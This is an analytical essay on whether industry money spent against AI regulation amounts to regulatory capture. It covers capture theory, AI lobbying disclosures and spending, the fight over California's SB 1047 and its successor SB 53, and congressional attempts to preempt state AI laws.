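# Is industry money against AI regulation the real regulatory capture?

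## Two opposite claims about who captures AI policy

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry deliberately and repeatedly steers its regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. In arguments over artificial intelligence, people use the phrase for two opposite claims. Some mean that large AI companies want safety rules because they would shut out smaller competitors. Others mean that the AI industry uses its money and access to weaken or prevent rules. Both groups say they are defending the public against powerful companies, but they disagree about whether legislators should pass AI laws at all.

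### The objection to safety rules

The accusation against safety rules goes back to a Senate hearing in May 2023, when Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, asked a Judiciary subcommittee to regulate his own industry. He proposed a federal agency that would license AI models above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licences of developers that broke safety standards. He added that the rules should not hold back small start-ups and open-source projects. This did little to reassure critics, because licensing is a standard example of regulation that protects existing companies from new competitors.

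Three weeks later, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI start-ups, published the best-known version of this suspicion in an essay called *Why AI Will Save the World*. He borrowed the economist Bruce Yandle's 1983 story about American restrictions on selling alcohol, which Baptists supported for moral reasons and bootleggers supported because closed shops sent them customers. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would profit if regulation created a cartel of approved vendors, protected from start-ups and open-source software. He thought the bootleggers often win. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, likewise casts "AI safety advocates" as the Baptists.

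In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused the AI developer Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was responding on X to an essay in which Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, described his fears about AI. Sacks also blamed the company for a wave of state AI legislation that he said was hurting start-ups. Altman's request is on the record, but the motive that Andreessen and Sacks attribute to such requests is an inference.

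Some safety campaigners share part of the worry, wanting strict AI law but distrusting the companies that ask for it. Connor Leahy, US executive director of the campaign group ControlAI, said in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) that "regulation should never come from industry", for the same reason that sport separates referees from players.

### What counts as capture

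The theory behind the objection comes from the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation and that it then works mainly for their benefit. A firm has good reason to organise and lobby because it has a great deal at stake in the rules that govern it. Each consumer loses only a little from a bad rule, so almost no consumer has reason to resist. Politicians respond to the people who lobby them. Stigler expected industries to obtain protection from competition, and his examples were state limits on the weight of trucks and the licensing of occupations.

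Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complained that Stigler's followers had made the diagnosis too easy. They looked for whoever gained from a regulation and concluded that the winners had arranged it. But every regulation moves income around, so a search for winners always finds some. Carpenter and Moss ask anyone who alleges capture to do three things:

- Give a "defeasible" model of the public interest, meaning an account clear enough that evidence or argument could show it to be wrong.
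- Show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's.
- Show that the industry intended the shift and acted for it, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Their account of regulatory capture requires more than a motive or a benefit. Altman's 2023 licensing proposal fails the test, whatever his reasons were, because Congress passed no licensing law in response.

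Capture also comes in degrees. Let *B* be the benefits of a regulation, *K* its costs, and *C* the loss that capture causes. Without capture, the regulation is worth having if *B* − *K* reaches some threshold *η*. Capture is strong when *B* − *K* − *C* falls below *η*, so that the public would do better with no regulation or a complete replacement. Capture is weak when the public gets less than it should but still gains. Writers in Stigler's tradition often go straight from finding capture to calling for deregulation, but weak capture does not support that step.

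Stigler described entry-barrier capture, in which established firms obtain rules that keep competitors out. Carpenter and Moss added corrosive capture, in which industry weakens, narrows or removes regulation. Their examples include weak enforcement and preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In the 1990s and early 2000s, for example, two federal banking agencies issued rulings that exempted national banks and federal thrifts (savings institutions) from state mortgage laws.

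Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the concluding chapter of the same book, judge that industry pressure to reduce regulation is "probably now considerably more common" than pressure to expand it. They point to the growth of health, safety and environmental rules, which apply across industries and leave fewer agencies devoted to a single industry. The book's introduction also gives a practical reason: firms can easily unite behind a demand for lower costs, whereas an entry barrier divides them into winners and losers.

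This is a judgement about American regulation in general, and it predates the AI laws now in dispute. It is a reason to look for corrosive capture in AI, but it does not show that it exists there. According to the same chapter, credible evidence of strong capture of any kind is hard to find, which should make both sides more cautious.

### The reverse capture thesis

The reverse capture thesis holds that the main capture in AI is corrosive, coming much more from money spent against regulation than from safety advocates who seek it. The thesis rests on three premises, each of which can be posed as a question about a particular case.

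1. Industry money mostly pushes against AI regulation. Which way did the money push?
2. That money changes policy. Did it change the outcome here?
3. The public is worse off as a result. Did the public lose by it?

Each premise can fail on its own. Companies might spend on both sides, as Anthropic's political donations suggest. They might spend heavily and lose, or they might kill a bill that would have done more harm than good. Carpenter and Moss's demands match the questions fairly closely, but the direction of spending is only the start of a case about intent, because a company can oppose a bill that it honestly thinks is bad for everyone.

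The argument has no settled name, and the people who make parts of it do not always make the whole. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* comes close to the whole argument, describing a "swift and aggressive narrative attack on AI regulation" and a reversal in the federal government's stance. Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) focuses on the harm. It uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country gains security by dismantling safety oversight in order to dominate AI, and argues that security needs stronger regulation. If Abiri is right, deregulation harms the public, but it would not be capture if a government deregulated out of fear of a rival power, without any company's urging.

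Commercial opponents of regulation are not necessarily accelerationists, people who want AI development to go as fast as possible and think that most regulation slowing it does harm. Andreessen is one, and he embraced the word in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023. But a company might fight the same bill because compliance costs money, or because it would rather deal with one federal law than fifty state ones. Spending records show what a company wanted done about a bill, but they are a poor guide to its philosophy.

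### Two studies of industry influence

Researchers have begun to study industry influence on AI policy directly. Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with policy experts in January and February 2024 for their paper of that year, *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* The experts included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. Four of the interviews were with experts at European or British organisations. The interviewer asked what AI companies wanted from policy and how they were trying to get it.

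Most interviewees feared that industry would bring about weak regulation or none. Only three discussed the use of AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted that it was happening. One said that AI developers had not yet had enough commercial success to care about protecting it, a reason that has weakened as AI products have found paying customers. The other thought that legal barriers to entry were irrelevant when training a model costs billions of dollars. But a former congressional staffer gave the entry-barrier claim some support, suggesting that a large company may want its existing practices written into law so that its competitors have to catch up while it spends nothing more.

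The experts described agenda-setting, meaning shaping which problems and solutions policymakers consider, as an important route of influence in 15 interviews and direct advocacy in 13. Donations and gifts came up in only four. The low figure for donations comes from interviews held before the industry set up Leading the Future, its super PAC for the 2026 midterms. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates.

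Most of the experts interviewed thought industry had not captured AI policy, and Wei and colleagues caution against making that accusation while the debate is still going on. The sample was not random, and it excluded anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. Wei and colleagues also set aside cases where industry influence might help the public. Still, the interviews show that a varied group of people close to the subject worried far more about too little regulation than about too much. The experts also named 14 different goals for AI regulation, so it will not be easy to agree on a model of the public interest.

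In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of capture, including lobbying, staff moving between government and industry, and playing down risks, and then searched 100 news articles for them. Twenty-five of the articles came from a collection that experts had gathered. The other 75 were Reuters stories published around the time of the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the negotiations over the European Union's AI Act. The researchers found 249 instances of the mechanisms. The most common argument they found in defence of the industry's position was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 articles.

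The count is less reliable than it seems. Two people read each article independently. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35, before settling their differences by discussion. The results also depended heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the experts' collection and 3% of the Reuters stories. Many of the instances concern companies that break or stretch existing copyright, privacy or antitrust law, which may be serious misconduct but does not in itself change the law.

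The list of mechanisms also has no separate heading for companies that seek licences or similar barriers against rivals, so the tally cannot show which kind of capture is more common. Birhane and colleagues say they do not measure how much capture occurs or how the mechanisms affect regulation. Yet they ask policymakers to treat the matter as an emergency, which their counts do not justify.

### Is it capture to fight a bill?

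Both studies treat lobbying as a possible route to capture. The obvious objection is that a company opposing a bill is doing what unions, churches and campaign groups also do. Legislators hear the arguments and vote, and voters can remove them. If losing to a richer opponent counts as capture, the word means little more than "my side lost". Brookings' *What is regulatory capture?*, a notice of a review of Carpenter and Moss's book, describes how the authority of social science can turn into "rhetorical weaponry". There are plenty of examples in the AI debate.

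Carpenter and Moss partly accept the objection. They think deregulation by elected bodies is less likely to count as capture than deregulation by an agency, because voters have a say over elected bodies, while an agency can drift from its legal duties without anyone's consent. But they do not exempt legislatures. Their definition covers regulation "in law or application", and state legislatures largely wrote the trucking and licensing rules that Stigler studied. If lobbying against a bill is ordinary politics, then so is lobbying for one, and the objection applies to Sacks's complaint about Anthropic as much as to the complaint about Andreessen.

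Capture means that industry directs regulation away from the public interest "consistently or repeatedly", so a single defeated bill is at most evidence of influence. A pattern of defeats could qualify if there is a good case that the bills served the public and that they failed because of industry pressure rather than, say, a governor's own doubts. The same standard applies to safety advocates suspected of capture, since Carpenter and Moss allow that activists can also capture a regulation if they value one good, such as safety, more than the public does.

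It is harder to say whether capture can exist where there is no regulation. The judge Richard Posner, in a chapter of the same book, argues that the word "capture" no longer fits, because it described firms that took hold of regulation and used it against competitors, whereas firms today mostly want to weaken rules. Moss and Carpenter accept his description of the change but keep the word and broaden its meaning. They call capture corrosive if firms make regulation weaker than legislators intended or than is in the public interest.

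Where no AI statute exists, the public interest is the only baseline, because there is no legislative intention to compare against. Anyone who alleges that industry captured policy by blocking a bill must therefore estimate *B* and *K* for a law that never took effect. Such an estimate is possible but contestable. The attempts since 2025 to override state AI laws are easier to judge in this respect, because states had already enacted some of those laws.

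### Safety talk as a tool for either side

Some scholars, as well as companies, argue that safety rules invite regulatory capture by creating barriers to entry. Thomas Metcalf's *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025) argues that AI safety regulation is especially vulnerable to capture because powerful incumbents can exploit it for economic or political advantage. The technology changes fast, companies know far more about it than regulators do, and a few firms hold most of the resources.

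Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, draws on Metcalf and goes further. He thinks courts can deal with most harms from new technology through general law on fraud, injury and contract, and that statutes written for one technology tend to entrench established firms. He notes that AI companies still ask for help against competitors, as when OpenAI recommended in March 2025 that the US government ban models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

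Dickinson's main example, however, supports the other side equally well. In 2018 a wealthy property developer threatened to put a strict privacy measure to California's voters. To head it off, legislators rushed through the California Consumer Privacy Act, relying in part on language from lobbyists. By Dickinson's account, the industry tried to shape the bill rather than kill it, and won vague definitions and helpful exceptions. Large firms could also bear the remaining costs more easily than small ones.

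So one statute shows both kinds of capture. The industry as a whole got softer rules, and the law's burden fell most heavily on smaller companies. Dickinson grants that the law still meaningfully expanded users' rights. If so, this is weak capture, and the public was better off with the law than without it.

Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that techniques companies present as answers to public concerns also give them a way to influence the law and resist oversight. These techniques include encryption, federated learning (training a model without gathering everyone's data in one place), evaluation frameworks and alignment methods. For example, a company can cite its own safety tests as a reason for the government not to require any. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues similarly said that companies pick out examples of responsible conduct partly "to demonstrate a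 reduced need for regulatory intervention".

The tactic would not be new. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the commission satisfied the popular demand for supervision while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal". Carpenter and Moss, who reprint the letter, warn that it proves only what one lawyer expected. But it illustrates how a company can praise safety, or even regulation, and want very little of it, so an executive's talk of catastrophe is weak evidence about which rules the company will support once a bill is proposed.

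It is also weak evidence about catastrophe, and neither capture claim can settle whether AI is dangerous. For example, the economist W. Kip Viscusi observed in 1992 that large firms no longer pushed for changes to American workplace standards for cotton dust once they had complied, presumably because the cost of complying kept newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss think he needed far more evidence. But even if he was right, cotton dust still damages workers' lungs.

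AI companies could profit from rules against a real danger, so the fact that they would profit is not evidence that the danger is invented. Companies also fight both good bills and badly drafted ones, so spending against a bill does not show that it would have prevented any harm. Whether the public lost when a bill failed depends on what AI systems can do and on what the bill would have made their developers do differently, and lobbying records don't cover either.

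## Federal lobbying and the fight over California's SB 1047

Quarterly disclosures by lobbyists in Washington are the main public record of what companies spend to influence federal AI policy. A lobbying firm names its client and estimates what the client paid it, while a company with its own lobbyists estimates its total lobbying spending. Both have to name the lobbyists, the subjects and bills they worked on, and the parts of government they contacted, but they don't have to divide the money between subjects or say which side of a bill they took.

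Meta's *Lobbying Report* (2025) for April to June of that year shows how little a lobbying disclosure can reveal. It describes lobbying on AI as "continued conversations on Artificial Intelligence", in a long entry that also covers copyright piracy, bullying and payment rules. Other entries cover undersea cables, taxes on digital services and visas for skilled workers. The report lists the AI Whistleblower Protection Act but doesn't say whether Meta wanted it to pass. Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April to June 2026 is almost entirely about AI and lists bills on chip exports and military AI, but it doesn't give the company's position on them either.

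Much paid influence never appears in the filings. People do not have to register as lobbyists for a client if lobbying takes up less than a fifth of their time working for that client, and companies need not report what they spend on public relations. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* gives the example of TurbineOne, a defence company that gets advice on its AI messaging from Forbes Tate Partners, one of the top 20 lobbying firms by AI revenue. Forbes Tate has not registered to lobby for TurbineOne, so nobody discloses the fees. Federal disclosure rules also do not cover lobbying of state legislatures.

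### Counting lobbyists

Public Citizen, an advocacy group that campaigns for stricter AI regulation, published a broad count of AI lobbyists in its report *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026). Tanglis and O'Grady searched filings from 2020 to 2025 for mentions of artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles or data centres. They took the total number of federal lobbyists from OpenSecrets, a research group that tracks money in politics.

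| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All federal lobbyists | 12,663 | 13,699 |
| Lobbyists reporting AI work | 1,332 | 3,570 |
| Share reporting AI work | 11% | 26% |
| Lobbyist-client pairs | 1,672 | 6,110 |

The last row counts lobbyist-client pairs, so a lobbyist with five AI clients counts five times, and the total rises when existing lobbyists take on more AI clients. Corporations and their trade groups accounted for 82% of the pairs in 2025. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most AI lobbyists, 91, followed by Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) had 42. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears among the 31 clients that Tanglis and O'Grady list.

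The count includes every lobbyist with at least one mention of AI in a year, even those who worked almost entirely on something else. Many of their clients are outside the AI industry. Walmart and the American Hospital Association each had 28 AI lobbyists, as many as the chipmaker Nvidia. The search also misses some lobbying, for example when a company writes "energy infrastructure" to mean data centres.

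Not all corporate clients want less regulation. The Recording Industry Association of America, which wants copyright law to protect its members from AI companies, paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government. Other clients have no interest in regulation. *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) describes a start-up called Coretsu, which sells AI tools to the government and paid five lobbying firms $610,000 in three months.

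Tanglis and O'Grady nonetheless write that the surge in lobbyists "has effectively throttled federal regulation of AI". Their data cannot support this claim, because they include no dollar amounts or lobbying positions and do not track what happened to any bill. The timing of the surge is weak evidence, since companies also hire lobbyists when they expect the government to act. Showing that lobbying throttled regulation would require a bill that had a real chance of passing and some evidence of why it failed.

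### What the companies spend

Bloomberg Government estimated that lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI work in 2025. The estimate includes the full fee from any filing that mentioned AI, even if the lobbyists also worked on other subjects, and excludes in-house lobbyists. Such estimates vary greatly with the method. Lovely's *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations* (2024) cites an OpenSecrets figure of roughly $94 million for the first three months of 2023 alone, when far fewer lobbyists reported AI work. OpenSecrets probably counted all lobbying spending by organisations with an interest in AI.

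Even Bloomberg Government's own figures are inconsistent. Oprysko reports its estimate for the first quarter of 2026 as more than $53 million, up 36% from a year earlier. That implies about $39 million for the first quarter of 2025, more than the fourth-quarter total of $37.2 million that it had earlier called a record. The increase is probably real, but its size depends on what Bloomberg Government counted.

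Totals for individual companies are more reliable. *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*, by Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics, puts Meta's federal lobbying in 2025 at $26.29 million. From the quarterly filings, Axios (2025) reported $8 million and $5.8 million for the first two quarters, and its *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026) reported $5.8 million and $6.5 million for the other two. These add up to $26.1 million, and rounding can explain the difference. Meta disclosed $24.4 million for 2024, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta, TikTok Fuel Advocacy As Lobbies Eye New Tax, Trade Fights* (2025).

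These totals cover every subject each company lobbied on, so nobody outside Meta can tell how much of the $26 million went on AI and how much on other subjects, such as children's safety or digital taxes. Meta spent another $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026, the most of any large technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

The specialist AI developers spend much less, though their spending is growing quickly. In 2025, OpenAI spent $2.99 million and Anthropic $3.1 million. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent nearly $2 million and OpenAI $1.2 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). For the third quarter, POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports only a combined figure for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia of about $7.5 million, up 23%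 from the previous quarter. That implies about $6.1 million in the second quarter, while Issue One's figures for the same companies add up to only $4.4 million, so POGO, a government watchdog, seems to count more broadly.

Andreessen Horowitz paid outside lobbyists $1 million in 2025, more than three times what it paid in 2024. Revolving Door Project's *Marc Andreessen* puts the firm's lobbying spending on AI, digital assets and other issues at $660,000 for the first quarter of 2026.

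The direction of this money is clearest for a16z. *Andreessen Horowitz's Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (Birnbaum and Seddiq, 2026) reports that the firm advises White House officials and Republican congressional aides and wants minimal regulation of AI. Anthropic is harder to place. It lobbied on AI safety standards, but it also had an urgent problem of its own in June 2026, when Commerce Department export controls took its models offline. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a campaign group for AI safeguards, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", though the POGO article also notes that some of the companies favour more oversight.

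### What SB 1047 would have required

The public positions companies took on California's SB 1047 are better evidence of what they wanted. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024. It applied to "covered models", those that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, which was more computing than any known model had used at the time. A company that adapted someone else's covered model took on the same duties only if it spent more than $10 million on further training.

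Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, describe the main duties in the version that the legislature passed. Developers of covered models had to:

- publish and follow a written safety and security protocol;
- take "reasonable care" to avoid causing or enabling catastrophic harms, such as mass casualties or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
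- be able to shut down the models under their control;
- undergo an independent audit and submit a statement of compliance every year.

Under the bill, a developer could train and release a model without a licence from the state, but would face legal consequences if it had been careless. "Reasonable care" is the ordinary standard of negligence law, which asks whether someone took the precautions a sensible person would have taken in the same position. Kohler and Klaus point out that AI developers already owe this duty under the common law. In their view, SB 1047 mostly clarified what developers had to do to meet it, while giving the state more power to act against companies that refused to test their models.

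### Who opposed the bill, and what they changed

Google and Meta opposed SB 1047 publicly, and OpenAI joined them in August 2024, saying that the federal government should handle serious AI risks. Microsoft was officially neutral. Lovely (2024), in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, found that a16z's opposition was the most coordinated and intense. Lovely, a journalist sympathetic to the bill, accuses the firm of misrepresenting it. For example, a16z claimed that developers would have to certify that their models could not cause harm. At the time, the bill required "reasonable assurance" and specified that this did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty".

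The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety sponsored the bill with two other campaign groups, Encode Justice and Economic Security California. Well-known AI researchers endorsed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Elon Musk also endorsed it. His company xAI was trying to catch up with the leading developers and would probably have had to comply.

Anthropic moved towards supporting SB 1047. It belonged to TechNet, a trade group that opposed the bill, but its own position in July was "support if amended". It mainly objected to what it called "broad pre-harm enforcement", under which California's attorney general could seek penalties from a developer that ignored the safety requirements even if its model had caused no harm. Anthropic wanted developers to write their own safety plans and to share liability if a bad plan contributed to a catastrophe.

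Anthropic got most of what it asked for. Lovely recounts that Wiener's team published amendments in mid-August that dropped a proposed regulator, replaced "reasonable assurance" with the weaker "reasonable care", and limited civil penalties to cases where a model had caused catastrophic harm or posed an imminent risk to public safety. The AI safety researcher Michael Cohen noted that Anthropic had also asked for weaker whistleblower protections and optional audits, and did not get them. Anthropic then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it was not certain of this.

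These amendments are the clearest evidence that industry pressure changed policy. The bill's supporters accepted them because they feared a veto and hoped to soften the opposition. But some of the changes may have improved the bill. Samuel Hammond, a think-tank fellow who had opposed the earlier text, called the result "a very reasonable bill". Anthropic, which Sacks would later accuse of regulatory capture, used its influence to make this safety bill less strict.

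It is harder to say whether industry pressure caused the veto on 29 September 2024. The legislature had passed the bill comfortably. Eight California Democrats in Congress asked Newsom to veto it, and Lovely notes that many of them had taken large sums from the technology industry. Newsom said he vetoed the bill because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, while smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. The bill's supporters found this hard to believe because its opponents had complained that it would regulate small developers too much. The supporters suspected that wealthy donors had persuaded him. They may be right, but the donors' access to Newsom does not show why he vetoed the bill.

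### Does the opposition refute the capture objection?

After the veto, supporters of SB 1047 saw the fight as evidence against the older accusation that AI safety rules are meant to shield large companies from competition. Opponents had called the bill a Trojan horse for the biggest AI companies, but three of those companies had then come out against it.

Lovely suggests why they might have behaved this way. He concedes that licensing could favour established companies, since they have to get past it only once. But SB 1047 relied on liability, and Lovely argues that "no firm wants to be exposed to more liability". A large developer stays exposed for as long as people use its models. It also has more money to lose in court than a start-up, which can go bankrupt before paying for the damage.

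The distinction is useful but slightly too simple. SB 1047 also required audits and written protocols, which cost money whether or not anything goes wrong. Such a rule can hurt small firms more than large ones, even if the large ones dislike it. Suppose compliance costs every developer $5 million a year. A company with billions in revenue will object but pay, while a start-up may decide not to train its own model. Both have reason to lobby against the rule, even though it leaves the large company with fewer competitors.

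The opposition of OpenAI, Google and Meta counts heavily against the claim that they were behind SB 1047, though it does not show that the bill would have been harmless to competition. Andreessen's story depends on bootleggers who support the ban, and Carpenter and Moss define capture as something the industry intends. A bill that happened to protect companies that fought it might be bad, but it would not be entry-barrier capture.

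Anthropic is the best remaining candidate for a bootlegger, a company that supports regulation because it stands to profit from it. It already had a written safety policy, so a law requiring one would have cost it less than it would have cost a competitor without one. But a company trying to burden its competitors would want strict enforcement, and Anthropic asked for weaker enforcement in SB 1047.

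### "Little Tech"

Andreessen Horowitz presented its opposition as a defence of small companies. In July 2024 its founders published *The Little Tech Agenda*, which argued that government policy threatened start-ups, which it called "Little Tech" in contrast to the established Big Tech companies. During the fight over SB 1047, the firm said the bill would burden "start-ups that are just getting off the ground".

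This is hard to reconcile with the thresholds. A new company does not spend $100 million on training one model, and Lovely asks why a start-up that could afford this could not also afford basic safety practices. Because a model had to pass both the cost threshold and the computing threshold, cheaper computing would not have brought small developers under the law. Some ambitious start-ups with rich investors would have been covered eventually, but they were competing directly with OpenAI and Google.

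Lovely also points out that a16z had invested in OpenAI and Facebook, and that Andreessen sat on the board of Facebook's parent company, Meta. These ties are a reason to doubt that the firm speaks for small companies, but they don't make the argument wrong. A better version of the argument doesn't depend on start-ups having to comply.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that the bill would hurt start-ups that depend on open models, which large developers such as Meta train and release for anyone to download and modify. If developers could be liable for what strangers did with these models, they might stop releasing them. "Meta will be fine, but AI start-ups will just die," LeCun warned. The $100 million threshold does not resolve this concern, because it exempts start-ups but not the large developers whose models they adapt.

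Wiener's amendments partly answered the objection about open models. They made clear that a developer did not need to be able to shut down copies outside its control, and the $10 million rule limited its responsibility for models that others had changed substantially. But a developer still had to take reasonable care that its original model would not enable a catastrophe, and it could not withdraw copies of an open model after release. We can only guess whether Meta, LeCun's employer, would have stopped releasing its largest models, and Meta was the company best placed to decide.

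### What California lost

If Kohler and Klaus are right that developers already owed a duty of reasonable care, both sides exaggerated what was at stake. Negligence law still applied after the veto. But courts usually apply it after somebody has been hurt, and it does not require a company to publish a safety plan or let an outsider check whether it follows one. SB 1047 would have required both before any disaster.

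In September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which restored part of it. The new law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed it. Unlike SB 1047, it doesn't require independent audits or the ability to shut a model down. The public therefore lost a year of required disclosure and, so far, the audits. This loss matters if companies' own accounts of their safety work are unreliable, but nobody has estimated what the audits would have cost or how many accidents they would have prevented.

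## The attempts to override state AI laws

Congress has passed no general AI statute, so most American AI rules come from the states. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that state legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025. States have enacted hundreds of AI laws over several years. Since May 2025, Republicans in Congress and the White House have repeatedly tried to override these laws. If industry is behind these attempts, they are a better test of corrosive capture than the defeat of a bill, because they would take away laws the public already has.

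### What the state laws require

The two state laws that matter most to developers of the largest models are California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Both apply to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and the heaviest duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million a year. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks and protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. They must also publish a report on each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents.

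These duties are light. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, points out that Elon Musk's xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a minimal framework, and that California has no realistic way to require a better one.

New York's law was stricter when the legislature passed it in June 2025. It barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amendments dropped that ban and cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million.

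Technology trade groups had lobbied against the stricter version, and the changes favored them. But Hochul had another reason to copy California, since matching laws are easier to defend against the complaint that every state has different rules. Industry pressure probably softened RAISE, as it did SB 1047, though Hochul's own preferences may explain some of the change.

### The ten-year moratorium

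The first attempt at preemption was a clause in the budget bill that the House passed by 215 votes to 214 on 22 May 2025. Sullivan (2025) reported in *A Federal AI Power Move... without a Real Preemption Clause* that the clause would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models", AI systems or automated decision systems. The Markup (2025) found that it would have blocked enforcement of more than 20 laws from the previous year in California alone.

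The Senate could pass the budget bill by a simple majority, but only if its provisions were mainly about the budget. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore turned the moratorium into a condition on federal money. His version offered states that paused their AI rules $500 million for AI infrastructure through BEAD, the federal programme that pays for broadband networks. The revised text called the moratorium a "temporary pause".

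Senators disagreed about how much money was at stake. Cruz said the condition covered only the new $500 million. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, argued in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that it covered the whole $42.45 billion programme. She gave the example of Utah, which had been allocated $317 million but had not yet passed the money on to broadband companies. On her reading, Utah could not have done so without giving up enforcement of its AI laws, including one that requires businesses to disclose when customers are dealing with generative AI. If she was right, few states could have afforded to refuse the condition.

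Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a compromise with Cruz that would have shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted some state laws. She then abandoned it, telling MeriTalk that the provision could let Big Tech "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed.

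### Who wanted it and who fought it

Trade groups' public statements are the best evidence of who asked for the moratorium. Cruz's side of the committee collected them in *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*. The US Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Technology Association both asked for the full ten years, and the National Retail Federation wanted a pause covering both existing and future laws. The National Association of Manufacturers warned of a "fifty-state patchwork". The American Innovators Network, which describes itself as the voice of Little Tech, also supported the pause.

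Individual companies' records are more mixed. In its March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI asked for relief from state AI laws and recommended a ban on DeepSeek's models. Andreessen Horowitz has argued publicly that Congress should govern how companies develop models while states police harmful uses.

The evidence that Meta wanted this particular ban is weaker. The Financial Times reported in June 2025 that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to pass it, but cited only unnamed people familiar with the effort. Lobbying disclosures don't settle the question, but they do show how much attention preemption got. Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Hill Watch Live* (2026) describes it as a dominant subject of AI lobbying in 2025. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed the ban as too blunt.

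An unusual alliance opposed the moratorium. According to Inside Privacy, it included 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and legislators from all 50 states. The conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress campaigned against the moratorium, as did parents who blamed online harms for their children's deaths. Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, once Trump's press secretary, organised the Republican governors' letter and called the vote "a monumental win", PBS reported.

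### The argument about a patchwork

Supporters of preemption say fifty sets of rules would be expensive to follow and might contradict one another. This is a weak argument against the laws on frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems. Bullock notes that the transparency rules in California, New York and Illinois are substantially identical, so a developer can write one framework for all three and meet the shortest deadline where they differ. The argument is stronger for laws on hiring software or chatbots, where states may define the same product differently and require different disclosures.

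The cost to small firms also depends on the law. The American Innovators Network said that complying with different state rules had become "a complete barrier to entry for startups". SB 53 and RAISE largely spare start-ups, but a small company that sells hiring software in twenty states may need legal advice on each state's rules. None of the groups in Cruz's collection estimated this cost. They make the entry-barrier objection but blame state legislators for the barrier. They could be right about some state laws, even though large companies repeat the argument.

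Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, told Fortune (2025) that "AI doesn't understand state borders" and that the Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce. There is also a democratic argument, because a developer usually trains one model for the whole country, so California's legislators can end up setting the terms on which people in Ohio get it. But this is a reason for Congress to write a national rule, which the moratorium did not contain.

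The last argument is about China. Trump wrote in November 2025 that without a single federal standard "China will easily catch us in the AI race". Strict enough rules might slow companies down so much that the United States loses its lead. But publishing a safety framework seems unlikely to have much effect on a company that spends billions of dollars on training.

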